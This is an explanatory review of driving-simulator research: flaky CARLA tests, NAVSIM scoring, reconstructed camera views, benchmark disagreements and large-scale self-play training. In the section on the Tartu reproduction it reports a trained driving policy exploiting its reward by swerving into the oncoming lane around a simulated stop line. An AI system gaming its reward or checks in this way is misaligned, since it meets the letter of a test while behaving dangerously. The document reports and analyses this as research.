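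A scenario counts as flaky here if it switches between pass and fail, or if it has one collision in some runs and two in others. Osikowicz and colleagues mention that this version of CARLA has a known fault in its collision detection, so some of the variation may come from miscounted collisions. Collisions with vehicles and driving too slowly varied most. Another main result, that the similarity of two runs falls below 10% after 12 seconds, is less severe than it sounds, because the measure multiplies the similarities of about 480 successive observations and actions. It would fall to 9% even if each pair were 99.5% alike.

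MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, gave consistent results in 997 of 1,000 scenarios. These tests had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different policy from the CARLA tests, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the engine.

Flaky results are also common outside this pair of simulators. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied several driving test set-ups in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. According to a summary by Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, between 4% and 68% of the tests were flaky by a weaker definition, and up to 74% by a stronger one. Fixing the seed doesn't always help. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even with the same seed.

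A score averaged over many routes is much steadier than the score on any single route. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version of their learner three times and tested each copy once. The final versions' scores varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points on Bench2Drive's 220 routes and by up to 7 points on the 36 longer routes of Longest6 v2. These spreads include differences in training as well as in the simulator. A five-point lead is therefore probably real on Bench2Drive but may be luck on Longest6 v2.

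The remedy for single scenarios is to run them several times. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) treats each CARLA run as one draw from a range of possible outcomes, pools runs with several seeds and reports an interval. Engineers who need to reproduce a particular failure can also shorten the test. In experiments with elevators and robots, Valle and colleagues removed parts of a test that weren't needed to trigger the failure, and the shorter versions often reproduced it more reliably.

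### Scoring one plan with NAVSIM

Another way to test a policy is to start from recordings of real traffic. The simplest measure is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, but this can reward dangerous plans. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives the example of a human driving at 100 kilometres per hour. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 is on average 18.75 metres from the recorded positions, while one that swerves 1.8 metres off the road at 100 is only 0.9 metres away.

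NAVSIM, which members of the research group KE:SAI helped develop, simulates a policy's plan for four seconds without letting the policy revise it, then scores collisions, progress, comfort and whether the car stays on the road. In a simplified version, the slow plan scores 0.70 and the swerve 0. Because the policy plans only once, NAVSIM needs little computation, but it can't show whether the policy would correct a small error or make it worse over the next ten seconds. The other cars also repeat their recorded movements regardless of the plan.

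### Camera views from a reconstructed street

A closed-loop test needs images from places the recording car never went. Neural reconstruction supplies them by building a 3D model from the recorded images. In one widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, the model is a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back:

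$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is a blob's colour and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.8, it supplies 80% of the colour and whatever is behind it supplies the rest. The program compares the drawn image with the real one, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. It can then draw the scene from a new position.

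NAVSIM's newer version prepares such views in advance at different positions, headings and speeds, and gives more weight to those the policy is likely to reach. AlpaSim, an open simulator from Nvidia, renders new views during the drive. Each action moves the car, and the policy makes its next decision from the resulting image.

In 2026 KE:SAI, Nvidia and OpenDriveLab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, organized a contest on the AlpaSim simulator with thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. Policies had to fit in 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and aim to produce a plan every 0.1 seconds. These limits address computing demands that CARLA's synchronous mode leaves out of its results, since the simulator waits for the policy to respond.

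Reconstruction reproduces real streets, including their shop signs, road repairs and parked vans, without manual modelling. It should therefore look more realistic than CARLA near the recorded path. Further away, the images become less reliable because the recording doesn't show some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, and the program has to leave holes or fill them with invented detail.

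Errors in depth also become visible when the car leaves its recorded position. Suppose the program places a sign 22 metres straight ahead when it is really 20 metres away. The sign looks right from the recorded position, but if the policy moves the car 3 metres to the side, the sign appears about 27 centimetres out of place. Serious mistakes take the car furthest from the recording, so the images are least trustworthy in the cases a safety test is meant to examine.

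In CARLA's hand-built scenes, a user can also change the sun or the rain with one command, while a reconstruction normally keeps the light and shadows from the day of filming. Nguyen and colleagues describe CARLA as the only widely used simulator that supports long drives, since a car in a reconstruction soon reaches the end of the filmed street. The two approaches are starting to merge. CARLA 0.9.16, for example, can use Nvidia's reconstruction software.

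### Do rankings agree between simulators?

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) tested one policy on six benchmarks, using the same network weights each time. The policy's only inputs are a front camera, the car's speed and optional target points. On each benchmark, it performed about as well as the best published policy that also learned only by imitating people and wasn't tuned for a particular benchmark. In AlpaSim, it beat Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 after training on about 1,800 hours of driving, compared with 80,000 for Alpamayo 1.

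This is good evidence that one policy can do well under six sets of rules. It doesn't show that the benchmarks rank policies in the same order, because each one compares this policy with a different rival. Second and third place could be swapped on every benchmark without changing the result. The training data also came mainly from the two collections behind AlpaSim's contest, so AlpaSim was fairly similar to what the policy had trained on.

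HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser v5 rank in that order on Bench2Drive and in the opposite order on Longest6 v2, although both benchmarks run in CARLA. With only three systems, a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six, but HiP-AD's drop from 86.8 on Bench2Drive to 7 on Longest6 v2 is too large to be noise. Its training data had been optimized for Bench2Drive, and small errors have more time to accumulate on long routes.

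Part of the disagreement may come from how benchmarks give directions. A policy that relies on target points will do well only where they lie neatly along the lane. KE:SAI tried to prevent this reliance by hiding each of the three points 91% of the time in the last stage of training, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) had none.

The result of a single test can also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system tested on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It passed in Udacity and failed in Donkey and BeamNG.

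To measure how well the six benchmarks agree, researchers would have to run ten or more unchanged policies on all of them, several times each, and compare the rankings. Few such policies exist, because most open driving models are tested on one benchmark or have their weights retuned for each. Averaging the six scores wouldn't give a reliable ranking, because the winner can depend on which benchmarks are included. KE:SAI is exploring item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each policy. It would let a hard AlpaSim scene count differently from an easy one, but a single ability score still wouldn't show that a policy is excellent on short routes and poor on long ones.

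## Speed against realism in driving simulators

In 2017, CARLA was so slow that its developers trained their reinforcement-learning driver for only 10 million steps. By 2025, researchers were training driving policies for a trillion steps in simulators that don't render images.

Unity's published timings are about 430 agent steps per second for the food-collecting task, which uses camera images, and 2,400 for the ball-balancing task, which uses only numbers. At those rates, a billion steps take about 27 days with images and 5 days with numbers. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report 10.5 million agent steps per second for a driving simulator they released in late 2026. At that rate, a billion steps take about 95 seconds.

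The OpenGigaflow and Unity figures aren't directly comparable. OpenGigaflow ran on eight graphics processors (GPUs) that are years newer than any Unity could have used. The Unity figures are for a single running copy of the engine, whereas researchers normally run many. A hundred copies of the ball-balancing task would cut 5 days to about 70 minutes if they didn't slow each other down. The tasks also differ, and OpenGigaflow's figure includes learning time, while Unity's covers only the exchange with the environment. Measuring how much the engine itself slows the simulation would require running the same driving task in both simulators on the same machine.

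### How batched simulators work

A batched simulator is one program that advances thousands of separate worlds together. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues developed one at Apple called GIGAFLOW, which they describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). It runs 38,400 worlds on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each.

A GPU is fast when it does the same arithmetic on a long list of numbers, so the simulator stores the positions of all the cars in all the worlds together and moves every car with one operation. A typical game-engine scene has much less of this kind of work for the GPU, because each object can have its own script.

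The cars also move by a very simple rule. The bicycle model treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slip. With wheelbase $L$ and steering angle $\delta$, the car follows a circle of radius

$$r = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}.$$

The model has no tyres or suspension, so nothing limits a car's speed in a bend. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and its wheels turned to 38 degrees follows a circle of radius 3.6 metres. At 10 metres per second, that requires a sideways acceleration of nearly three times gravity, which no ordinary car can manage. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that agents took sharp curves at impossible speeds, which made it necessary to add a friction limit.

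Each car receives a list of nearby objects and pieces of road instead of an image. Sisask and colleagues include up to 63 objects, with six numbers each, and 200 pieces of road, with four numbers each, for a total of fewer than 1,200 numbers. A small color image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 numbers, and the engine has to render it first. With the list, the policy also doesn't have to learn what a car looks like.

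In GIGAFLOW, all the road users share one policy, so the GPU can choose all their actions in a single pass through one network. The network has about six million parameters and makes 7.4 million decisions a second while collecting experience.

A driving simulator can give up graphics and still use a game engine. *GPUDrive* presents a simulator built on Madrona, a game engine that runs many worlds on a GPU, and reports more than a million simulation steps per second. But a simulator's raw speed can be a poor guide to how fast agents learn in it. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counted only the steps that a learning agent used, on one consumer GPU. The last column gives the time until agents reached their destination in 80% of attempts.

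| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | About 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | About 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | About 4 minutes |

Cornelisse and colleagues attribute GPUDrive's lower training speed to memory layout and batching overhead. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 350 million steps for Nocturne's agents and about 77 million for PufferDrive's, so learning became more efficient as well as faster.

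Speeds reported by different laboratories are hard to compare, even for the same simulator. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists GIGAFLOW at 530,000 steps a second, but GIGAFLOW's developers report 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second.

### A trillion steps of self-play

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the GIGAFLOW policy entirely by self-play, with no recordings of human driving. The cars drove on eight maps based on CARLA's, which the program stretched, sheared and flipped at random. Each car started at a random place and had to reach random destinations without crashing. A full training run took just under ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It cost less than $8,000, based on the developers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

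If every car had the same policy and the same goals, each would learn to expect polite copies of itself. GIGAFLOW avoids this with reward conditioning. The reward of agent $i$ is a weighted sum of several terms, such as reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying red lights:

$$R_i = \sum_j c_{ij} R_{ij}$$

The program draws new weights $c_{ij}$ for each agent and gives them to the policy as an input. Sisask and colleagues copied this design and published their exact terms. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and hitting another car at speed $v$ subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 0.1 loses only 0.2, less than it gains from one waypoint. A driver with a weight of 1 loses 2, as much as it gains from eight waypoints. One network therefore produces both reckless and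 careful drivers. Drivers don't receive each other's weights, so each has to allow for the possibility that an approaching car won't brake.

Most traffic is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts it well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the steps, keeping those whose outcome was clearly better or worse than the critic had predicted.

In one of their test scenes, an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got past. They began to merge at about 5 billion, and even at 10 billion, cars from the far left merged only sometimes. A researcher who stopped after a billion steps could easily have concluded that self-play doesn't teach merging. One copy of Unity's ball-balancing task would need 24 days just to produce 5 billion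 steps.

The finished policy beat the previous best on three benchmarks without further training: CARLA; nuPlan, which builds short scenes from recorded driving; and Waymax, which does the same with recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. The CARLA result is the least surprising, because the training maps were variants of CARLA's. The policy received exact positions, so its scores can't be compared with those of camera-based drivers such as TransFuser v6.

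The most quoted figure is the average distance between incidents, which was more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. But that test used self-play, so the other drivers were copies of the policy. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Its developers examined each one and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene is under 100 metres long, so the policy drove at most 4,410 kilometres in total, or less than 900 kilometres per such collision. This comparison is harsh, since the scenes start in the middle of traffic and contain recording errors. Even so, a gap of more than three thousandfold suggests that the 3 million kilometre figure depends heavily on the other drivers.

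### TerraZero, DriveZero and an open version

TerraZero, by Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition, also uses self-play, but it takes its road layouts from real maps and adds scripted hazards, including construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked cars and jaywalkers. Pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks each have their own movement model. The policy receives less information about the road than GIGAFLOW's does, and in 30% of cases the program hides a car's destination from it.

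TerraZero also runs its worlds on CPUs and uses the GPU only for the policy. It reaches 1.3 million steps a second with one server GPU but only 2.8 million with eight, perhaps because the CPUs limit the speed.

On nuPlan's standard test, TerraZero scored 94.19, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW and 92.13 for PDM-Closed, a strong planner with hand-written rules. The lead of 0.4 points over GIGAFLOW is too small to mean much. TerraZero's lead was larger on InterPlan, which adds rare hazards to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42 for PDM-Closed. TerraZero was trained on the same kinds of hazard, so the result shows that training on generated construction sites helps a policy handle the benchmark's construction sites. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle kinds of hazard absent from its training. GIGAFLOW has no published InterPlan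 score, so it is hard to tell how much the scripted hazards contributed.

A high nuPlan score doesn't mean a policy drives like a person. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores only 82.05, probably because the simulated traffic reacts, so it no longer moves as it did around the real car.

*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) uses self-trained driving as the first stage of a camera-based system. A teacher policy with exact knowledge of its surroundings learns by PPO in interactive worlds built from driving logs. A second network then learns to copy the teacher's driving using only cameras. Because the teacher accepts a goal as an input, Wang can find out what it would have done on the same street with a different destination, which isn't possible with a recording. The teacher averaged 93.57 over three nuPlan tests, each with reactive and non-reactive traffic, and beat the replayed human on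 all three. It searched through possible actions while driving, so its average isn't directly comparable with TerraZero's single score.

OpenGigaflow is the open reproduction of GIGAFLOW. Charraut and colleagues, from the car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University, released the simulator, training code and trained policies. They again train on CARLA maps, and report that the recipe GIGAFLOW ran on eight GPUs now needs only one. They say the policies match GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero on benchmarks. With the release, outside researchers can change one part of the recipe at a time and find out which parts are necessary.

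### Failures in a smaller reproduction

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu tried to reproduce the approach with PufferDrive, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. One used a network like GIGAFLOW's with added memory, and the other used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Both fell far short of the original results. The first three rows of the table give driving scores on CARLA routes, and the last gives the share of Waymax scenes with a collision.

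| Test | GIGAFLOW-like network | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax collisions | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Scale is an obvious possible explanation. The networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. The first trained on 630 years of driving, the transformer on 57, and GIGAFLOW on 9,500. Neither of the smaller networks had trained on CARLA's maps, and both sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns of a kind that may have been missing from their training. A policy left its route in 45% of the scenarios.

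However, many of the transformer's lost points had other causes. It hit cars and pedestrians on CARLA about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it kept breaking traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of its red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which their simulator allows and CARLA penalises. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to drive around the simulated stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This exploit is similar to box surfing in hide-and-seek and would be dangerous on a road.

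The policy also ignored stop signs, which it had not been penalized for doing. In 62% of the 117 violations, it had no other vehicle to interact with. In 24%, it gave way before or after the stop line instead of at it, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

Tests on the Tartu map show that self-play driving differs from human driving even when no cars crash. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither had slowed down. None collided, but in 59% of the scenes the main-road car gave way to the side-road car, which should have waited. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

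It makes sense that self-play produces this, because two copies of a policy need to agree on who goes first, and any shared habit will do. Human drivers share a particular habit, but the reward doesn't specify which one. More training would probably make the cars better at agreeing with each other, but I don't expect it to teach them the local rule.

The policy also handled pedestrians poorly under a reward that had no term for them. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the person was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove past behind them in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Passing behind a pedestrian is efficient and usually harmless in a simulator where people walk at a fixed speed along a fixed line, but real pedestrians sometimes hesitate or turn back.

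The random reward weights produced varied drivers, and the reckless ones were overrepresented in crashes. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a driver. The other driver's weight made little difference. A driver's own care isn't enough to prevent a crash, which is another reason to doubt safety figures from traffic made up of one policy.

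### Anchoring self-play to human drivers

One way to teach human habits is to penalise a policy for straying from them. SPACeR, which Wu and colleagues use as a comparison, first trains a reference model on recorded driving. Then the agents learn by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from that model. In simplified form, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - \beta\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{human}}\big)\Big], \qquad D = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a)},$$

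where $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose human drivers on a side road wait 90% of the time and push in 10%. A policy that pushes in 20% of the time has a $D$ of 0.04, and one that pushes in half the time has 0.51. Small departures are therefore cheap, and the policy can still learn to avoid a crash that the reference model would have caused.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated road users behave like real ones. The simulated road users continue a recorded scene for eight seconds in each of 32 runs, and the score depends on how probable the real behaviour is, as estimated from those runs. The table gives scores from the 2024 edition. The last column is the average distance in metres between a vehicle's recorded path and the closest of its simulated paths.

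| Method | Human driving used | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | Starting points and goals | 0.710 | 0.648 | 12.73 |
| SPACeR | Starting points, goals and reference model | 0.741 | 0.729 | 4.10 |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 6.07 |

PPO and SPACeR both took starting points and goals from recordings, so the difference between them is reasonable evidence that the anchor helps. The gain for vehicles was only 0.03, but the path error fell by two thirds. TerraZero nearly matches SPACeR on vehicles without using any human driving data, and its simulated vehicles collide about a sixth as often. It does clearly worse on pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements are less constrained by lanes and traffic rules.

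On the 2023 edition, a policy that never moves scored 0.501 and the recorded humans scored 0.722. GIGAFLOW scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632. GIGAFLOW's score is therefore only about halfway between those of a stationary car and a human driver, so "naturalistic" overstates its realism.

An anchor also inherits the gaps in its recordings. Wu and colleagues point out that Waymo's data contain very few cyclists and incomplete traffic-light information. A good realism score also doesn't establish that a car gives way correctly, since junction conflicts make up a small part of most drives. Running an anchored policy through the 63 Tartu scenes would test this more directly.

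### A world made of boxes

Policies trained on lists of objects can't drive from camera images. Photorealistic simulators can supply those images, but far too slowly for billions of training steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified images instead. Its simulator, Gigapixel, adds a batched renderer based on Madrona to PufferDrive, and draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Gigapixel produces about 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, its faster renderer is about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets with Gaussian splatting.

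Even Gigapixel is too slow for learning by reward alone. Rowe and colleagues first trained a teacher on object lists for 25 billion steps, following GIGAFLOW's method. Gigapixel would need almost six days to produce that many steps, not counting the time a large camera network takes to learn from them.

The camera policy, or student, instead learns by imitating the teacher in closed loop, a method called DAgger. The student drives every car in the scene from rendered images. At each moment, the program copies the scene, lets the teacher drive the copy for a short time, and trains the student to plan the path the teacher took. If the student drifts towards the kerb, it gets an example of how to recover from that position. Recordings of good human driving seldom contain such examples. With a small network, the student reached a given level of performance in about 1/3,000 as many steps as reinforcement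 learning.

To adapt the network to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues paired photographs from recorded drives with Gigapixel's drawings of the same moments. They kept the planning part of the network fixed and trained only the vision part, until a photograph produced nearly the same internal signals as the drawing. Without this signal matching, the average HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

They also compared three ways of training the same student in Gigapixel, using the full adaptation each time.

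| Training in Gigapixel | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Copying fixed examples | 18.6 |
| Closed-loop imitation, student drives one car | 30.1 |
| Closed-loop imitation, student drives every car | 33.2 |

Most of the gain comes from training the student on its own mistakes. Self-play adds about three points, part of which may come from the extra examples that every car in the scene supplies.

A stronger version of the student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. On the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the student scored 21.6 and the human-trained network 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained network often escaped by driving fast, while the student gave way and got stuck. When they did crash, the human-trained network's average speed was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the student. On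 NAVSIM's newer version, the student scored 50.1 and the human-trained network 48.3, but adding simulated recovery examples to the human data raised the human-trained network's score to 54.7.

The student has the same difficulty as the learners in the LEAD study, because its teacher has information about cars that are hidden from the camera. The boxes also leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. The vision part can learn what rain looks like from photographs, but the planning part has never been trained to drive in it.

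### Which kinds of fidelity planning can do without

Visual fidelity is the clearest case of realism that matters for some driving skills and not others. Policies that receive no images lead the nuPlan tests, and a camera policy can learn most of its planning from bounding boxes. Learning when to merge or how to pass a stopped van evidently doesn't require realistic images, but learning to recognise the van or notice a change in the road surface does.

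The evidence on physical fidelity is more mixed. GIGAFLOW's simple vehicle model was good enough for CARLA, where the cars have more complicated dynamics. But Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the training program varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the policy's input. This variety seems to have substituted for an accurate model, at least at city speeds. Sisask and colleagues varied friction between 0.7 and 1.3, so a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4 lies well outside that range. None of the benchmark results above tests emergency braking on such a road.

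Behavioural fidelity is the hardest to judge, because the benchmarks have little of it. Most of the moving cars in nuPlan's reactive tests and in Waymax follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. In Waymax, the cars keep to paths that people drove, but the formula controls their speed. A policy trained without any human examples can do very well in this traffic, but that doesn't show how it would do among drivers who expect the car on the side road to wait, and the Tartu scenes give some reason to worry.

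Researchers could test whether this matters with fairly little effort. They could run the same set of planners twice, once among cars that follow the formula and once among road users anchored to human driving, and check whether the planners rank in the same order both times.
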